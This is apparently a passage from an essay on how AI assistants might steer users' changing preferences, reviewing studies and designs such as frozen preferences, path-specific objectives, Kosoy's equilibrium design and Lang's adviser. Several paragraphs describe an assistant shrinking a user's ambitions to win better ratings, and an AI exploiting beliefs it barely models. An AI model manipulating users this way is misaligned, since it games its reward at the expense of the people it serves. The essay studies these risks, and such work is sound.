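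Shirali's model keeps a person's tastes fixed during a session, so it describes a conflict within one self. Other research suggests that repeated use does change people. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people come to like what they have chosen, especially when they had no strong preference beforehand. This fits Leo, who may not be sure how much he cares about the cello on a tired Tuesday evening. The paper also describes an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged certain pairs of people in a network to cooperate, and cooperation rose across the whole network. The agents changed how people behaved, but that doesn't show that they changed what people wanted.

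None of these studies shows an AI choosing between a user's future selves because one would be easier to satisfy. Most of the simulated therapy patients already wanted what the chatbot encouraged, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harmful behaviour. Still, an AI could steer people without representing their future selves. Training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, so if users give better ratings once their ambitions shrink, it will favour behaviour that shrinks those ambitions.

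Researchers could test for this by training two copies of an assistant, rewarding one for how satisfied its users were each week and the other for how well it served the goals its users had stated at the start. If the first copy's users ended up with more modest goals than the second copy's users, that would be evidence of steering. The evidence would be stronger if the first copy had also received lower ratings in the early weeks, because we would expect that pattern if it were giving up early satisfaction to make those users easier to satisfy later.

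### Holding on to the preferences a user has now

The simplest protection is to freeze the user's present preferences and have the AI serve those permanently. *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model* (Armstrong, 2017) shows what the user could lose. It models a person who cares about long-term goals and short-term pleasures, and discounts the pleasures faster. If each turn of delay reduces the weight of a goal by 1 per cent and that of a pleasure by 10 per cent, then fifty turns ahead, goals keep about 60 per cent of their weight and pleasures about 0.5 per cent.

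The person never acts on these figures, because when the fiftieth turn arrives, its pleasures have their full weight again. But an AI that froze the preferences at the start would keep using the figures, and would soon plan a life with almost no pleasures. Discounting both at 1 per cent would make the preferences consistent, but distant pleasures would count more than a hundred times as much as before. Armstrong also considers designing a new reward function that keeps roughly the person's usual mix of purpose and indulgence. That seems closer to what most people would want, though someone would still have to decide which mix is usual.

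In a comment on the post, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy defends freezing by arguing that an agent designing another to act for it will give the new agent its own present utility function, because that choice scores best by that function. This explains well what the present self would choose if nothing else mattered to it, but it doesn't show that the present self is entitled to choose for everyone Leo might become. If Leo came to prefer baking to music for reasons of his own, a frozen assistant would still book him cello lessons at fifty.

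*Path-specific objectives* are less rigid. They count only some of the causal routes by which an action can affect the score. Steering changes Leo's life, and it also changes the preferences by which he judges that life. His numbers separate the two effects:

| Effect of steering | Change in score |
| --- | --- |
| His life and the cost of steering, judged by the musician | 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.55 = −0.55 |
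| The change of judge from musician to viewer | 0.95 − 0.10 = +0.85 |
| Total | +0.30 |

A path-specific objective can count the −0.55 and ignore the 0.85, so the assistant has no reason to steer Leo. Carroll and colleagues group this kind of work, by Farquhar and others, with the natural-shifts approach, which judges a life by the preferences the person would have developed without the AI. The assistant would therefore let Leo drift towards baking if he would have done so without it.

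Designers who use such an objective have to estimate what Leo would have wanted without the assistant. This becomes harder the longer he has used it, and harder still if all his friends use one too. An assistant that ignores the benefits of changing him may still change him by accident. The objective, like natural shifts, also does not reward helping someone develop better preferences than he would have reached alone, which is much of what a therapist or teacher does.

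Kosoy later proposed a design that lets the user's values change but gives the AI no reason to change them. The AI learns by asking the user questions. The design treats the user as a separate player in a game after each possible history of the AI's actions and observations. Each player has his own beliefs and reward function, and chooses only what the AI does at that point. The AI follows an equilibrium of this game, in which each player makes the best choice according to his own beliefs and reward function, given what the others will do.

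Leo on Monday and each Leo who might exist on Tuesday are separate players. Monday's Leo may be unsure how much he values the cello. If he expects Tuesday's Leo to know more about that, he will want the AI to help him find out and to leave important decisions until then. But he has no reason to want videos that would simply make him stop caring about music, because Tuesday's Leo would then use the AI for something else. In equilibrium, the AI therefore helps the user learn what he values and avoids changing those values.

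If Leo becomes a viewer for some other reason, the AI will serve him as a viewer, so in this respect future selves fare better under Kosoy's design than under freezing. But a future self's satisfaction still has no weight of its own when an earlier player decides whether to create him. The present self also keeps some power over later ones, since Monday's Leo could have the AI delete the video app to limit what Tuesday's Leo can do.

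It will often be hard to tell whether a person has learned what her values are or changed them. After C's child is born, she may say that she has discovered how much she always wanted to be a mother, or that the child changed her. Her behaviour could be the same in both cases. Kosoy's design relies on what the user believes about this, but an AI that asks the questions can influence those beliefs.

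Kosoy also points out that the design guarantees nothing if the user's beliefs are too complicated for the AI to model accurately. The AI might then understand those beliefs just well enough to exploit them. To guard against this, Kosoy adds a second requirement. If the AI runs until some event, such as the arrival of a better AI, and the best available plan takes over from there, the result must not be much worse than if a cautious baseline had been in charge until then. This requirement is also hard to guarantee, because an AI can't rule out that some future argument would change the user's answers.

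### Advisers that question the user

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, considers AI advisers meant to help people live better by their own standards. Such an adviser would build two models of its user, one of the person as he is and one of the person he hopes to become. When he asked a question, it would give the answer most likely to bring the two closer together. But people's hopes change, and they can be vague, romantic or contradictory. Lang calls this the *Anchoring Problem*. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold the user to the values he started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever he hopes for now.

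Measuring a user's progress against his original hopes has the same faults as freezing his preferences. Measuring it against his current hopes leaves him open to steering, because an assistant can close the gap by lowering those hopes. Leo's assistant could help him play better, or it could help him to want less. If it measured only the gap, it would have reason to choose whichever was quicker.

Lang answers that the adviser should reason with the user. It should point out where his stated values, hopes and behaviour don't match, and ask whether he has changed his mind or is just giving in to temptation. It should accept a radical change of direction only for a radical reason, such as a transformative experience. If Leo skipped practice for a month, the adviser would ask whether he still wanted to play.

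This would catch some steering, especially if Leo had never noticed how many evenings he was losing to videos. It works less well for slow changes. Lang notes that values can shift too gradually for anyone to notice until some conflict reveals the change, and by then Leo may sincerely say that he has lost interest. C would pass the test easily, because few reasons are as radical as having a child. That would justify the adviser in following her new values, but Simone couldn't use it to work out beforehand whether she would be better off as C.

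Kanwal and Tran's proposal has a similar limit. They want designers to control how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences, and to keep that development coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. A ban on manipulation might protect Leo, but requiring endorsement would not, because he would endorse his life whether he became the viewer or the musician.

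Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a person's preferences change too much and depend too heavily on context to be the target for a general assistant. They propose that it should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. Human professions already work partly in this way. A cello teacher who talked her pupils into giving up because she thought they would be happier watching television would be a bad teacher, even if she were right about their happiness.

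Such a standard could forbid Leo's assistant from steering him even if no one knew the viewer's weight. Simone's case is harder because she is asking for help with a choice that will change her whatever she does. A good assistant would give her accurate information and not push her towards either life. But if she asked whether C or N would be better off, it would need the same unit and zero as her human adviser.
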